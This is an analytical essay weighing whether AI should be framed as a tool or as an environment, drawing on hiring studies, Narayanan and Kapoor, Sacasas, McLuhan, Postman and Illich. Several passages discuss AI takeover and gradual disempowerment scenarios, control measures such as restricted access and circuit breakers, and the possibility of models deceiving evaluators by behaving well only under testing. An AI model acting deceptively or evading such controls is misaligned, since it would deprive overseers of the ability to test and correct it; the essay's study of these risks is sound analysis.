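# AI as a Tool or as an Environment: What Each Framing Shows and Misses About Risk

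## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work which used to need a human mind, such as writing a letter, ranking candidates or planning a project. Most of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply. People disagree about how dangerous these systems are, and part of that disagreement is about what kind of thing to treat AI as when looking for dangers. Some treat it as a tool whose risks depend on who makes it, how well they make it, and how people use it. Others treat it as an environment that, like a road network, changes the conditions in which everybody acts, including people who never use it.

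*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" and argues that keeping control takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, published in a newsletter on technology and culture, L. M. Sacasas (2026) writes of AI: "It is an environment, and you are in it." Sacasas was objecting to the advice that all will be well if people use AI wisely. On this account, a person can pick up a tool and put it down, but an environment affects even people who are careful.

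The two statements conflict less directly than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly talking about control, meaning who sets the aims and who can overrule the machine, while Sacasas is talking about how people's perception and judgment change. Someone could keep full control of a chatbot, able to reject every suggestion or switch it off, and still come away with different habits of mind.

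The tool and environment framings affect which facts people collect, whom they hold responsible and where they look for a remedy. Neither is a forecast that events could prove wrong, though people often present a framing and a forecast together. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They predict that large economic and social effects will take decades. Someone could reject that timetable and keep the tool framing, since a tool that spreads in five years is still a tool. Nor does the framing imply that AI is unimportant, because Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that the choice of framing matters because the way people talk about AI influences how they design it,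 regulate it and teach others to live with it.

### One job application, three framings

A job applicant pastes an advertisement into a chatbot, asks for a cover letter, changes a line or two and sends it off. The employer's AI system scores her letter and résumé and passes a few applications on to a recruiter. This is now ordinary. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that recruiters process about 291 applications for each hire, against roughly 100 in early 2021, and that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system. Both figures come from recruiting companies, and AI is only partly responsible for the increase in applications, since one-click application buttons explain some of it.

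In the tool framing, AI is an instrument that serves its users' purposes, so risk depends on design, deployment and use. Someone who holds this view sees two tools and two users here. They would ask whether the chatbot made up a qualification and whether the applicant checked. They would also ask whether the screening system discards good people or discriminates, and who at the company answers for that. These are real concerns. In one survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates.

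There is also some evidence that careful use helps. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a large online market for short remote jobs. In April 2023 the platform gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter to fit the job post. Most of the machine-written letters were sent with little or no editing. Among letters by the same worker, an extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with an increase of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, which is about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. This is a correlation, and workers may edit more when the job suits them. The tool framing leads people to look for this kind of evidence.

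The environment framing is the view that AI changes the surroundings in which people perceive, choose and compete, whether or not they use it. Someone who holds this view would also consider another applicant, who wrote her own letter. Tailoring a letter used to take time, so an employer could infer that the applicant had read the post and wanted the job enough to spend an hour on it. Once a button can tailor every letter, the employer can infer much less from a tailored letter, whoever wrote it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found this pattern on a digital labour platform. Before generative AI, employers there strongly preferred workers who customised their applications. Afterwards the preference disappeared, and customising no longer predicted who would complete the job.

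Cui and colleagues also measured the effect on people who did not use the tool. They scored more than five million letters for tailoring, or how closely the important words matched those in the job post, then checked how well the score predicted a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. So tailoring a letter also became less useful to workers who did their own writing. This is non-user exposure, the effect of a technology on people who have chosen not to use it. Employers relied more on reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the platform. The link between those scores and callbacks grew by 22%, which may favour established workers over newcomers.

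The evidence is limited to two job categories on one platform in 2023. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had come out a month before the button did, so some of the letters in the "unassisted" group may have come from another chatbot. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages. The meaning of a cover letter changed for everyone on the platform, as someone using the environment framing would expect, but nobody has shown that the market as a whole worked less well.

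That leaves the agent framing, the view that AI systems pursue goals and that people should assess them as actors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Margaryan quotes in order to disagree, puts it bluntly: "AI is not a tool, it is an agent." Harari's reason is that AI can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan replies that agency takes forethought, intention and the capacity to reflect on oneself, none of which she grants to current machines. (Companies also sell "AI agents", programs that carry out a task over many steps. Buying one does not commit anybody to the agent framing.)

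In the hiring case, someone with the agent framing asks whether the screening system favours applicants for reasons the employer never gave it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports what looks like an example. The researchers had several language models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, then asked the models to judge between versions. Most models preferred their own rewriting to the human original, even with content quality held constant. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

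Xu and colleagues attribute this apparent favouritism to a model implicitly recognising text it produced, and they argue that this recognition tilts its judgment. Their explanation requires no plan or motive. The models they tested, including GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Losing control, suddenly or gradually

The argument over framings matters more for the largest harms in a risk assessment than for small ones like a bad shortlist. A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it is, and what would reduce it. One of the largest harms is loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or correct AI systems or a society that depends on them.

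The older scenario is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems seize control quickly and against human resistance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of more recent scenarios, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith among the writers who developed it. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without AI systems coordinating to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea under that name and gives the central role to competition, in which organisations that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not.

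Researchers use "gradual" in different senses. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks such risks down into steps that an assessor can model. It describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require such an event. In its milder version, people stay rich and the economy grows, but human preferences have less and less influence on what the economy does. An assessor who watches for a critical event could miss this change entirely.

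Hiring fits the gradual picture and has little to do with the sudden one. Kulveit and colleagues mention it among the decisions that businesses may increasingly hand to AI. One employer that lets a system pick its shortlist gives up very little, since it can go back to reading applications next month. The worry is that once nearly every employer has done the same, and applications arrive by the hundred because applicants have automated too, a firm that goes back to human readers will fall behind.

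The agent framing is only loosely associated with sudden takeover, and the environment framing with gradual disempowerment. Someone who sees AI as a tool can easily describe gradual disempowerment too, as a very large number of users each deciding to delegate a bit more.

### Three separate questions

Much of this repeats an older argument about technology in general. Technological determinists think technology develops partly by its own logic and strongly shapes society. Social constructivists think social groups, interests and meanings decide what a technology becomes and does. The essay *Critical Constructivism* puts this view in terms of alternative designs, which may have different social effects, and the many parties that compete to influence the choice among them. Media ecologists, the best known of whom is Marshall McLuhan, study media and technologies as environments that shape perception,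 thought and social life.

These schools are not all answering the same question. Media ecologists are mostly describing what kind of thing a technology is. Determinists and constructivists are arguing about what drives it, and often also about how much people can do about it. In debates on AI the three questions tend to collapse into one:

- What kind of thing is AI?
- What drives its adoption?
- How much can people still change?

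"It's only a tool, so we are in charge" and "It's an environment, so resistance is pointless" reach opposite conclusions, but both rest on an unsupported inference from what AI is to how much people can change. Even careful writers make this mistake to some degree. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, and above all the idea that AI is an agent that helps determine its own future. But whether AI is an agent is a separate question from whether technology drives social change. Determinists made their case about mills and railways, which nobody considers agents.

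Narayanan and Kapoor separate the questions more clearly in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion to their essay. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which to intervene. They also concede that competition in law and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI feed arms races of little value to society, and that not using AI has become "somewhat of an active choice". So a person can call AI a tool and still think that it spreads more through rivalry than through anyone's free decision. On the other side, Sacasas quotes, with some reservations, the historian Leo Marx's line that technology, as such, "makes nothing happen", which suggests that Sacasas is not a simple determinist.

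The résumé screener shows that these questions can have different kinds of answers. Its preference for machine-written text is an environmental effect because it lowers the chances of people who wrote their own résumés. Employers and applicants both drive it, because automated applications give employers a reason to automate screening, and automated screening gives applicants a reason to write with AI. Still, Xu and colleagues reduced the preference with two simple measures. In one, they instructed the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. In the other, they had smaller models, which were worse at recognising their own text, vote alongside the main one. Across the models they tested, these measures cut the preference for machine-written over human-written résumés by 17% to 63%. An employer could try the instruction immediately, without anyone having to stop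 using AI.

The cover letter is a different case, even though it faces the same pressures in the same market. No instruction to a model will bring back the information that a tailored letter used to carry, because anyone can now tailor a letter with little effort. Any fix has to change the market. Galdin and Silbert think the damage depends on how crowded a market is, and that in a less crowded one AI might even help by letting workers show which kinds of job they want. Freelancer.com already limits workers' monthly bids to six for free members and 100 on the Plus plan, as Cui and colleagues note. A lower limit might mean that applying for one job again requires giving up the chance to apply for another. That is a guess, but if it works, the platform would have to apply it, because an applicant can't achieve the same thing by using her chatbot wisely or doing without one.

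## The case for treating AI as a tool

When people call AI a tool, they are sometimes describing it as an instrument with no purposes of its own. At other times they are setting a goal for designers, to build systems that calculate and advise while people act. Or they are laying down a rule that some person or company must answer for whatever a system does.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A court could hold a company liable for everything its software does even if the software pursued goals of its own, much as a court can hold an owner liable for a dog. The description could be true of today's chatbots even if every laboratory were building AI that doesn't fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people "can and should" stay in control of AI. The "can" is a claim about what AI is like and the "should" is a goal, and evidence for the first doesn't settle the second.

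### Tools without neutrality

Critics of the tool framing often attack a different claim, that technology is neutral, meaning that it is good or bad only depending on how people use it. Some people who call AI a tool believe this, but they don't have to. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal papal letter on protecting the human person in the time of AI, argues that technology is not neutral, because it "takes on the characteristics of those who ...". The letter also calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance".

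The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay thinks the Pope has rejected neutrality in name only. In a passage that Sacasas quotes with approval, Barba-Kay argues that the Pope's position is just what people mean when they call a technology neutral, which is that it can serve good or ill and it's up to us to choose well. To Barba-Kay, calling AI a valuable tool that needs vigilance is like recommending cocaine with a pinch of salt. His reasoning is that a tool has a limited set of uses and a person picks it up for one of them, while AI has as many uses as language does and, like a drug, alters the conditions under which people choose and think. If AI alters users' judgment, their vigilance protects them less.

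Barba-Kay's first point seems only half right. Someone who thinks technology is strictly neutral blames only the last person to use it, such as the employer who switched on a résumé screener that prefers machine-written résumés. Leo's sentence also includes the company that trained the model, its investors and the regulator, which makes a large difference to who pays and who has to change something. So someone can deny that technology is neutral and still see AI as a tool.

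But Leo's sentence attributes whatever is wrong with a technology to the character of some group of people, and some effects don't originate there. Employers stopped learning much from tailored cover letters because the letters came to take so little effort to produce. That would have happened even if the button's designers had been people of excellent character and every applicant had used it honestly. Barba-Kay's second point, about the conditions of choice, does apply to cases like this.

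Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, reads the encyclical differently. He takes its main target to be a "system logic" that gradually subordinates human judgment and dignity to the demands of data extraction, whether or not any bad actor misuses the technology. If he is right, Barba-Kay's objection applies to the sentence about neutrality but not to much of the rest of the letter.

### Control without alignment

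The fullest defence of the tool framing comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. With the help of their own later restatement in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the argument can be set out like this:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers make it more capable.
2. A long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects on society.
3. People and institutions have levers all along that chain.
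4. So people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting a system to act as its developer or user intends.

They illustrate the argument with phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into handing over passwords. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, because the fraud lies in how the criminal combines the email with other steps. Training the model to refuse such requests will therefore block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better and don't require changing the model.

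Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to systems that misbehave without anyone intending harm. In their account, humans lose control in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, then use it against human interests. People who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the first step to happen and work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep more capable systems from gaining that power. Engineers already know ways to do this, such as limiting a system's access to what its task needs, making its actions reversible, auditing it before and during use, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit.

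Organisations also protect themselves by trying systems out on minor work before trusting them with anything important. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would not trust it with another errand. This safeguard might fail if a system behaves well only while people are testing it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it.

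### Testing the premises

The first premise is about where harm occurs, but the cause may lie elsewhere. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Patients were at risk only once hospitals used the tool, which fits the premise, but the mistake was made during development. Outsiders also hardly see some kinds of deployment. A laboratory that uses a new model for its own research has deployed it, and may have done so without any customer or regulator having a say.

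Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on history to support the second premise. Electric dynamos did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, and the gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Generative AI looked similar early on. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. These figures are more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that only newer adoption figures can update them, since their argument predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. A striking new model is therefore not evidence against the argument, though fast adoption in work with serious consequences would be.

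The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. The logic seems correct. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are only proposing to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. This more modest claim leaves open how long the similarity will last, and they say they don't know what lies beyond the period they describe.

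They also make an important exception for attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to use a model, while a criminal who wants to break into the hospital's computers can start using one immediately. Because few steps separate a new capability from its misuse, their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from that capability.

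Most of the dispute over gradual disempowerment is about the third premise, because a means of controlling AI is of little use to an organisation that would go out of business by using it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They write that when a human has to approve every action of an AI system, the human tends to become a rubber stamp, or the arrangement "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". They also call letting AI systems carry out larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation".

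They answer that firms that neglect safety under competitive pressure mostly do worse in the market. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber, notorious for lax safety, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets fail, regulation has worked before. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all competed by cutting back on safety, until the law made them bear the costs of the harm they did.

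Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went the other way. TikTok's success pushed its rivals towards feeds built on recommendations, revenue did not track public benefit, and regulators were slow. They explain the difference mainly by how easily people can trace a harm to its source. Everyone knows which company's car was in a crash, but researchers still argue about what social media does to people.

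By that standard, hiring looks more like social media. If a screener passes over an applicant because she wrote her own résumé, she gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. She can't complain about a preference she doesn't know exists, and the employer may never find out that it lost a good candidate.

A deeper problem with the market check is that it would weaken as AI became more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep control of AI because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. That reason for keeping people in charge lasts only as long as the AI is unreliable. But the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from AI that makes decisions well and cheaply, so more reliable AI would strengthen it. Regulation could still keep people in charge, but it would have to restrict delegation that works, which is harder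 to argue for than preventing steamboat explosions.

They see less reason for a race between countries. Accidents caused by lax rules happen mostly in the country that has them, so they compare AI with nuclear power, where there was no arms race, rather than with nuclear weapons. They set military AI aside as needing separate analysis, which is a reasonable way to limit an essay but leaves out the area where declining a useful system may be hardest.

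### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor pair this argument with a policy of resilience, which they define in its simplest form as a system's capacity to deal with harm, through preparation as well as repair. Some of their proposals have little to do with AI itself, such as protecting the free press. Others would increase governments' knowledge and capacity, through transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise, or help defenders directly, through early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The most contested proposals include releasing models openly, so that anyone can download and run them. They recommend this cautiously because they think it would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

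They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open models. Nuclear nonproliferation could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think a rival state can match the best models within months. If a country relies on keeping AI scarce, one leak or one cheaper training method undoes its defence. They prefer the approach taken to computer worms, which was to improve software, patch it faster and reward people who reported flaws. This did not require restricting access to the internet, though for a time during the transition 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

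None of this rules out regulation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work they admire, the argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes or labour displacement. Someone can also accept the policy without accepting the tool framing. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the idea that AI is merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because defenders would fall behind if they slowed down while their adversaries sped up.

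The weak point of resilience is that it needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to keep acting for years. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government has so far done too little, and they attribute the appeal of drastic measures partly to its inability to make ordinary policy. For a sudden shock, this is a familiar problem that money and competent people could do a lot to fix. Gradual disempowerment is worse for the plan because it would weaken the institutions that are supposed to carry it out. For example, a legislature that depends on AI for drafting, analysis and contact with voters is not an independent defence against dependence on AI.

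### Who has agency

Margaryan bases her case for the tool framing on the nature of agency rather than the history of technology. She contrasts it with two rival framings, AI as a competitor to humans and AI as a collaborator. Her objection to the collaborator framing rests on the view that collaboration requires partners of similar status who can act intentionally and bear moral responsibility. A machine can do neither, so calling it a partner gives it a standing it doesn't have and lowers the person's. Margaryan adds that when people say a machine has taken over human agency, the agency has really passed to those who design and control the machine.

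That is a strong argument for the rule about responsibility. When a company says "the algorithm decided," it points to something that can't be blamed, and Margaryan directs attention back to the people who can be. The argument is a weaker reason to expect people to stay in charge, because humans could stop exercising their agency even if only humans can be agents.

Margaryan thinks the tool framing is right, but she warns that people may come to depend on AI tools and on the logic those tools encode, which could reduce their autonomy. This warning comes close to the environment framing. She also recalls J. C. R. Licklider, a computing pioneer who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals while computers did the routine work, but who admitted that people might end up serving the machines more than being served by them.

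### Can anyone wield a language model?

In October 2026 two programmers disagreed about whether AI is a tool at all. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published an article titled *"AI" Is Not a Tool*, and Huahai (2026) replied a day later with *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. According to Huahai, Hickey argues that language models are automation, and that automation isn't a tool because nobody can wield it. A carpenter guides a chisel through the wood and feels it respond, but someone who asks a model for a finished piece of work hands the work over and, Hickey thinks, gives up the intention, feedback and expertise that go with doing it.

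Huahai replies that many tools automate work. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions a machine can run, does a great deal without supervision, but programmers still direct it by choosing its input and checking its output. They can direct a language model in the same way, by asking it to explain some code, checking the explanation against the source, testing the change it proposes, and rejecting the change and asking again if necessary. Doing this well takes expertise. Huahai considers an unpredictable model a worse tool, but still a tool. He agrees with Hickey that delegating work can deprive people of the chance to learn, and that people who read a summary instead of a paper miss much of what the paper would have taught them.

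Huahai seems to be right on the narrow point, since Hickey's argument requires that no one can wield a model, and a programmer who tests and rejects its suggestions is wielding it. But if skilled, attentive use is what makes a model a tool, then whether AI is a tool varies from one use to the next. On Freelancer.com, workers who reworked their machine-written letters were wielding the model, while those who sent the letters unedited were delegating to it.

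Rich Hickey's earlier post *Thanks AI!* shows how far delegation can go. It reproduces an email thanking him for creating Clojure, signed by Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Hickey complains that the email expressed a feeling nobody had felt. Whoever started the program is responsible for the email, so the rule about responsibility still holds. But it would be odd to say that they used the model as a tool to thank him.

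### Tool AI as something to build

Even if AI systems are not tools by nature, people can still try to build them that way. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool in this sense works out which action would best achieve some aim, just as an agent does, but presents the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, instead of performing the action itself.

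The difference lies in what happens after the thinking, so a tool in this sense could be extremely intelligent. It also doesn't matter whether the machine has intentions or can reflect on itself, which is what Margaryan cares about. The design does need a person who can judge the advice. Judging it is easy when the advice is a route across town, but much harder when it is a plan with thousands of steps to restructure a company.

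In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that such designs would not last, for economic and technical reasons. The economic reason is that a person who must read and approve each recommendation is slow and expensive, so a business that lets the system act will beat one that doesn't. The technical reason is that a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time, so it should learn faster and become more intelligent than one that waits for instructions. If Branwen is right about both, the safer design is also less profitable and less capable.

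Events since then have largely supported Branwen's argument. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor still described the gap between what models could do and what they could do reliably as a major barrier to useful agents. By late 2026, agents are in wide use, especially in programming, where they often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers went beyond systems that only give advice, and customers adopted agents once they worked well enough.

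This is good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence of how strong it is. Many people use agents to save themselves trouble, not because a rival would otherwise drive them out of business. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to study whether firms that wanted to keep AI in an advisory role could do so and stay in business. People can also use agents while keeping control over them. A programmer can let an agent edit files in a single folder and make it ask before deleting anything, which is the sort of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

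The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, revived the design goal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). His version allows some autonomy. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, and that developers should build powerful systems that lack at least one of the three. By this standard, a highly intelligent program that only predicts how proteins fold is acceptable because it isn't general. Aguirre doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily, so he asks for legal limits on the computing power used to train and run models, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties.

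People who want AI to remain a tool disagree about whether governments should restrict it. Aguirre wants governments to cap the most powerful systems because he expects competition to turn tools into agents. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such restrictions as nonproliferation, which they expect to concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else less able to cope when the restrictions fail.

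## The case for treating AI as an environment

Whether governments cap the most powerful AI systems or rely on ordinary regulation, people still have to judge how much to depend on them. Writers who call AI an environment suspect that living with AI changes this judgment. They take most of their argument from three critics of technology who died before modern chatbots appeared: Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English; Neil Postman, an American critic of television; and Ivan Illich, a former Catholic priest who wrote about schools, medicine and machines.

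### The medium and its content

McLuhan argued in *Understanding Media* (1964) that newspapers and television affect people more through the medium itself than through the articles and programmes that researchers usually study. He used "medium" for any technology that extends the human body or senses, including clothing as well as radio. His slogan "the medium is the message" means that a medium matters because of the change of scale, pace or pattern it brings to human affairs. In his view, railways created new kinds of cities, work and leisure whatever freight they carried, and machines changed how workers related to one another whether the factory made cornflakes or Cadillacs.

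McLuhan thought electric light showed this best because it has no content, unless somebody uses it to spell out a brand name. People can perform brain surgery or play baseball under it, and he called the choice "a matter of indifference". He was interested in how electric light let people do either after dark. Most other media take an older medium as their content, as a film takes a novel. He compared content to the meat a burglar brings to distract the watchdog, because the audience thinks about the story and ignores the film as a form.

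A chatbot's content is the text it writes for a particular person. The change of scale is that fluent, made-to-order text now takes almost no effort to produce. As a result, tailored cover letters lost much of their value to employers, almost regardless of what any one letter said.

### Why people overlook environments

McLuhan later restated the idea in terms from Gestalt psychology, the study of how people perceive wholes and parts. In *On Growth*, a collection of interviews, Willem Oltmans (1974) asked him what he meant by "ground". The figure is the thing people attend to, such as a car, and the ground is everything around it, such as roads, filling stations and oil companies. When cars were new, people expected them to take city dwellers back to the country. McLuhan said they were looking at the car and didn't foresee that it would need surroundings far bigger than itself. People who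 have never driven still have to live in towns laid out for drivers, and in McLuhan's account it is these surroundings that change people's lives.

In an interview with Playboy (1969), McLuhan gave two explanations of why people overlook such changes. One was that when a technology extends a sense or an organ, the nervous system numbs the affected area, which leaves people as unaware of the technology's effects as a fish is of water. He offered no evidence for this, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

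McLuhan's other explanation is that people see an environment clearly only after a newer one has replaced it. This seems much more plausible. Few people would have described the hour it took to write a cover letter as part of how hiring worked until writing one no longer took an hour. He added that rapid change is easier to recognise than slow change. If he was right, people could miss gradual disempowerment even if every step towards it were public.

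### Postman on ecological change

Postman defined media ecology in 1970 as "the study of media as environments", in a passage that appears in the Media Ecology Association's *What Is Media Ecology?* An environment, in his sense, shapes what people can see, say and do, and gives them roles to play. A courtroom has explicit rules about who may speak and when, but a medium's rules are mostly unspoken, and people miss them because they assume they are dealing with "merely a machine".

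He also distinguished between a technology, which is a machine, and a medium, which is "the social and intellectual environment a machine creates" (quoted in Rogers State University's notes on his work). By this distinction, AI can be called both a tool and an environment. For example, the engineer who installs a résumé screener treats it as a machine, but it also helps create an environment for everyone who applies.

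In a talk that Strate (2004) quotes, Postman started from the biological meaning of "medium", the substance in a Petri dish in which a culture grows. He proposed that a medium in his sense is a technology in which a human culture grows and acquires its politics and habits of thought. The comparison draws attention to newcomers, such as a recruiter who started work last year and has no memory of applications from before chatbots to compare with today's.

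Postman's best-known claim is that technological change is ecological, not additive. In a passage that the blogger bbowman (2024) reproduces, he wrote that removing the caterpillars from a habitat leaves a new environment, because the conditions of survival have changed for everything else that lives there. He applied the same reasoning to history in his 1998 talk *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, where he said that Europe after the printing press was a different Europe, not the old one with a press added.

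The useful part of this argument is its point about how people adjust to AI. Someone who checked only whether Freelancer.com's letter-writing button produced accurate, well-written letters would not have found that employers came to rely more on reputation scores.

Postman's claim that "It changes everything" is an exaggeration, and he contradicts it in the same talk when he says that every new technology helps some people and harms others, while a few "remain as they were". He says printing would have made little difference to him as a Jew in the sixteenth century, because it would not have mattered to him whether Martin Luther or the Pope had inspired a pogrom. How far a technology's effects spread has to be checked case by case. The letter-writing button, for example, changed what letters meant to employers but did not measurably change total hiring or wages.

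### Illich on tools and systems

Illich made his name criticizing tools and institutions that had grown beyond people's control. According to Sacasas, Illich decided late in life that this work was inadequate because he had not seen that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems. *The Two Lives of Ivan Illich*, in La Vie des idées, describes a system as no longer clearly distinct from the person who uses it. A hammer is clearly separate from the carpenter, who can hang it up and walk away. Illich called this separation "distality". Sacasas writes that people cannot stand outside a system the way they can stand over a tool.

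The idea is suggestive but unfinished. Sacasas says that, as far as he knows, Illich never worked it out at length. Accounts of when the change happened range from the mid-twentieth century to the 1980s. Thinking After Ivan Illich's *Introduction to The age of systems in Illichs later thinking* (2022) reports that many of Illich's readers and friends fall into an embarrassed silence when asked about it. The philosopher Martin Fortier, a firm opponent, thought a lack of empirical evidence could defeat the hypothesis.

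The claim that people "cannot stand outside" AI could mean two things. It could mean that giving up AI doesn't help, because an applicant who stops using a chatbot still has to apply in a market where a tailored letter counts for little. It could also mean that people can't judge independently whether AI is good for them, because AI has already influenced their judgment. The hiring studies are evidence for the first claim but have almost no bearing on the second, which is Sacasas's main concern.

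### Sacasas's argument, step by step

Sacasas writes as an essayist and says he is partly venting frustration, so setting out his argument in steps makes it tidier than he does:

1. A tool stays outside the person who uses it, who can put it down again.
2. AI alters the judgment with which people decide how to use it.
3. Careful use of AI therefore does not protect the user.
4. The right response is to train people's perception, and not just to teach them to use AI wisely.

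The statement about tools is mostly a definition. Taken strictly, very few things would count as tools. Postman observed that people who can write stop valuing great feats of memory, so even a pen changes its users. Sacasas could drop the definition without weakening the argument much, because the argument depends on how AI affects judgment.

Sacasas's claim that AI alters judgment is empirical, and so far he supports it mainly with two anecdotes, which he labels as such. A reader at a company of 600,000 people wrote to him that the most careful teams there were getting worse at telling good options from those that were only safe. A computer scientist described subtle shifts in his own awareness and judgment, and harm to junior colleagues.

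The reader's report makes the right comparison, between careful teams and others, but nobody measured anything. Cautious people may both use AI carefully and prefer safe options, even without AI. The computer scientist noticed the change in himself, so his experience is awkward evidence for a change that careful people are supposed to miss. Sacasas also cites smartphones and social media, which he calls a society-wide experiment of nearly 20 years. They are a reason to take the worry seriously, but an experiment on a whole society has no comparison group.

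He makes a better argument by quoting Charley Johnson's reply to the writer Steven Johnson, who advises people to use AI as a researcher, tutor and editor. Steven Johnson knows that models flatter people, so he suggests asking them for counterarguments. Charley Johnson replies that a counterargument written by a model is still a fluent, confident framing that the user didn't come up with, and that people can surrender their judgment to it as easily as to the original claim. This explains how a sensible precaution could fail, but it would take studies of users to show how often it does.

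Care may still help even if AI alters judgment. Alcohol alters judgment too, and people protect themselves by deciding before the party to leave the car at home. Similarly, a student could write a first draft before opening a chatbot, and a school could hold some exams on paper. Sacasas partly answers this point. He borrows Pascal's idea that people wrongly imagine they can always do what they can do once, and he argues that these machines require constant vigilance and wear it down. That is a good reason to doubt advice that depends on constant willpower, but it is a weaker objection to rules people set in advance, and weaker still when a school or an employer enforces them. Showing that careful use gives no protection would require evidence that careful and careless users change by about the same amount.

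The proposal to train perception assumes that such training works, which is also an empirical claim. Sacasas takes the proposal from McLuhan, who saw his job as a teacher as training new perception, and from Illich, who called for a new asceticism, a disciplined recovery of the senses. Neither tested it, and Sacasas offers it as a thesis for readers to consider. He would also need to explain why trained perception can resist AI's influence if careful judgment can't.

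McLuhan did not think private discipline would be enough. He told Playboy that the individual is helpless against environmental change and that only a whole society could respond, once it recognised the challenge. Training may help people notice a change and demand action, but it would not make an employer read an applicant's letter with more interest.

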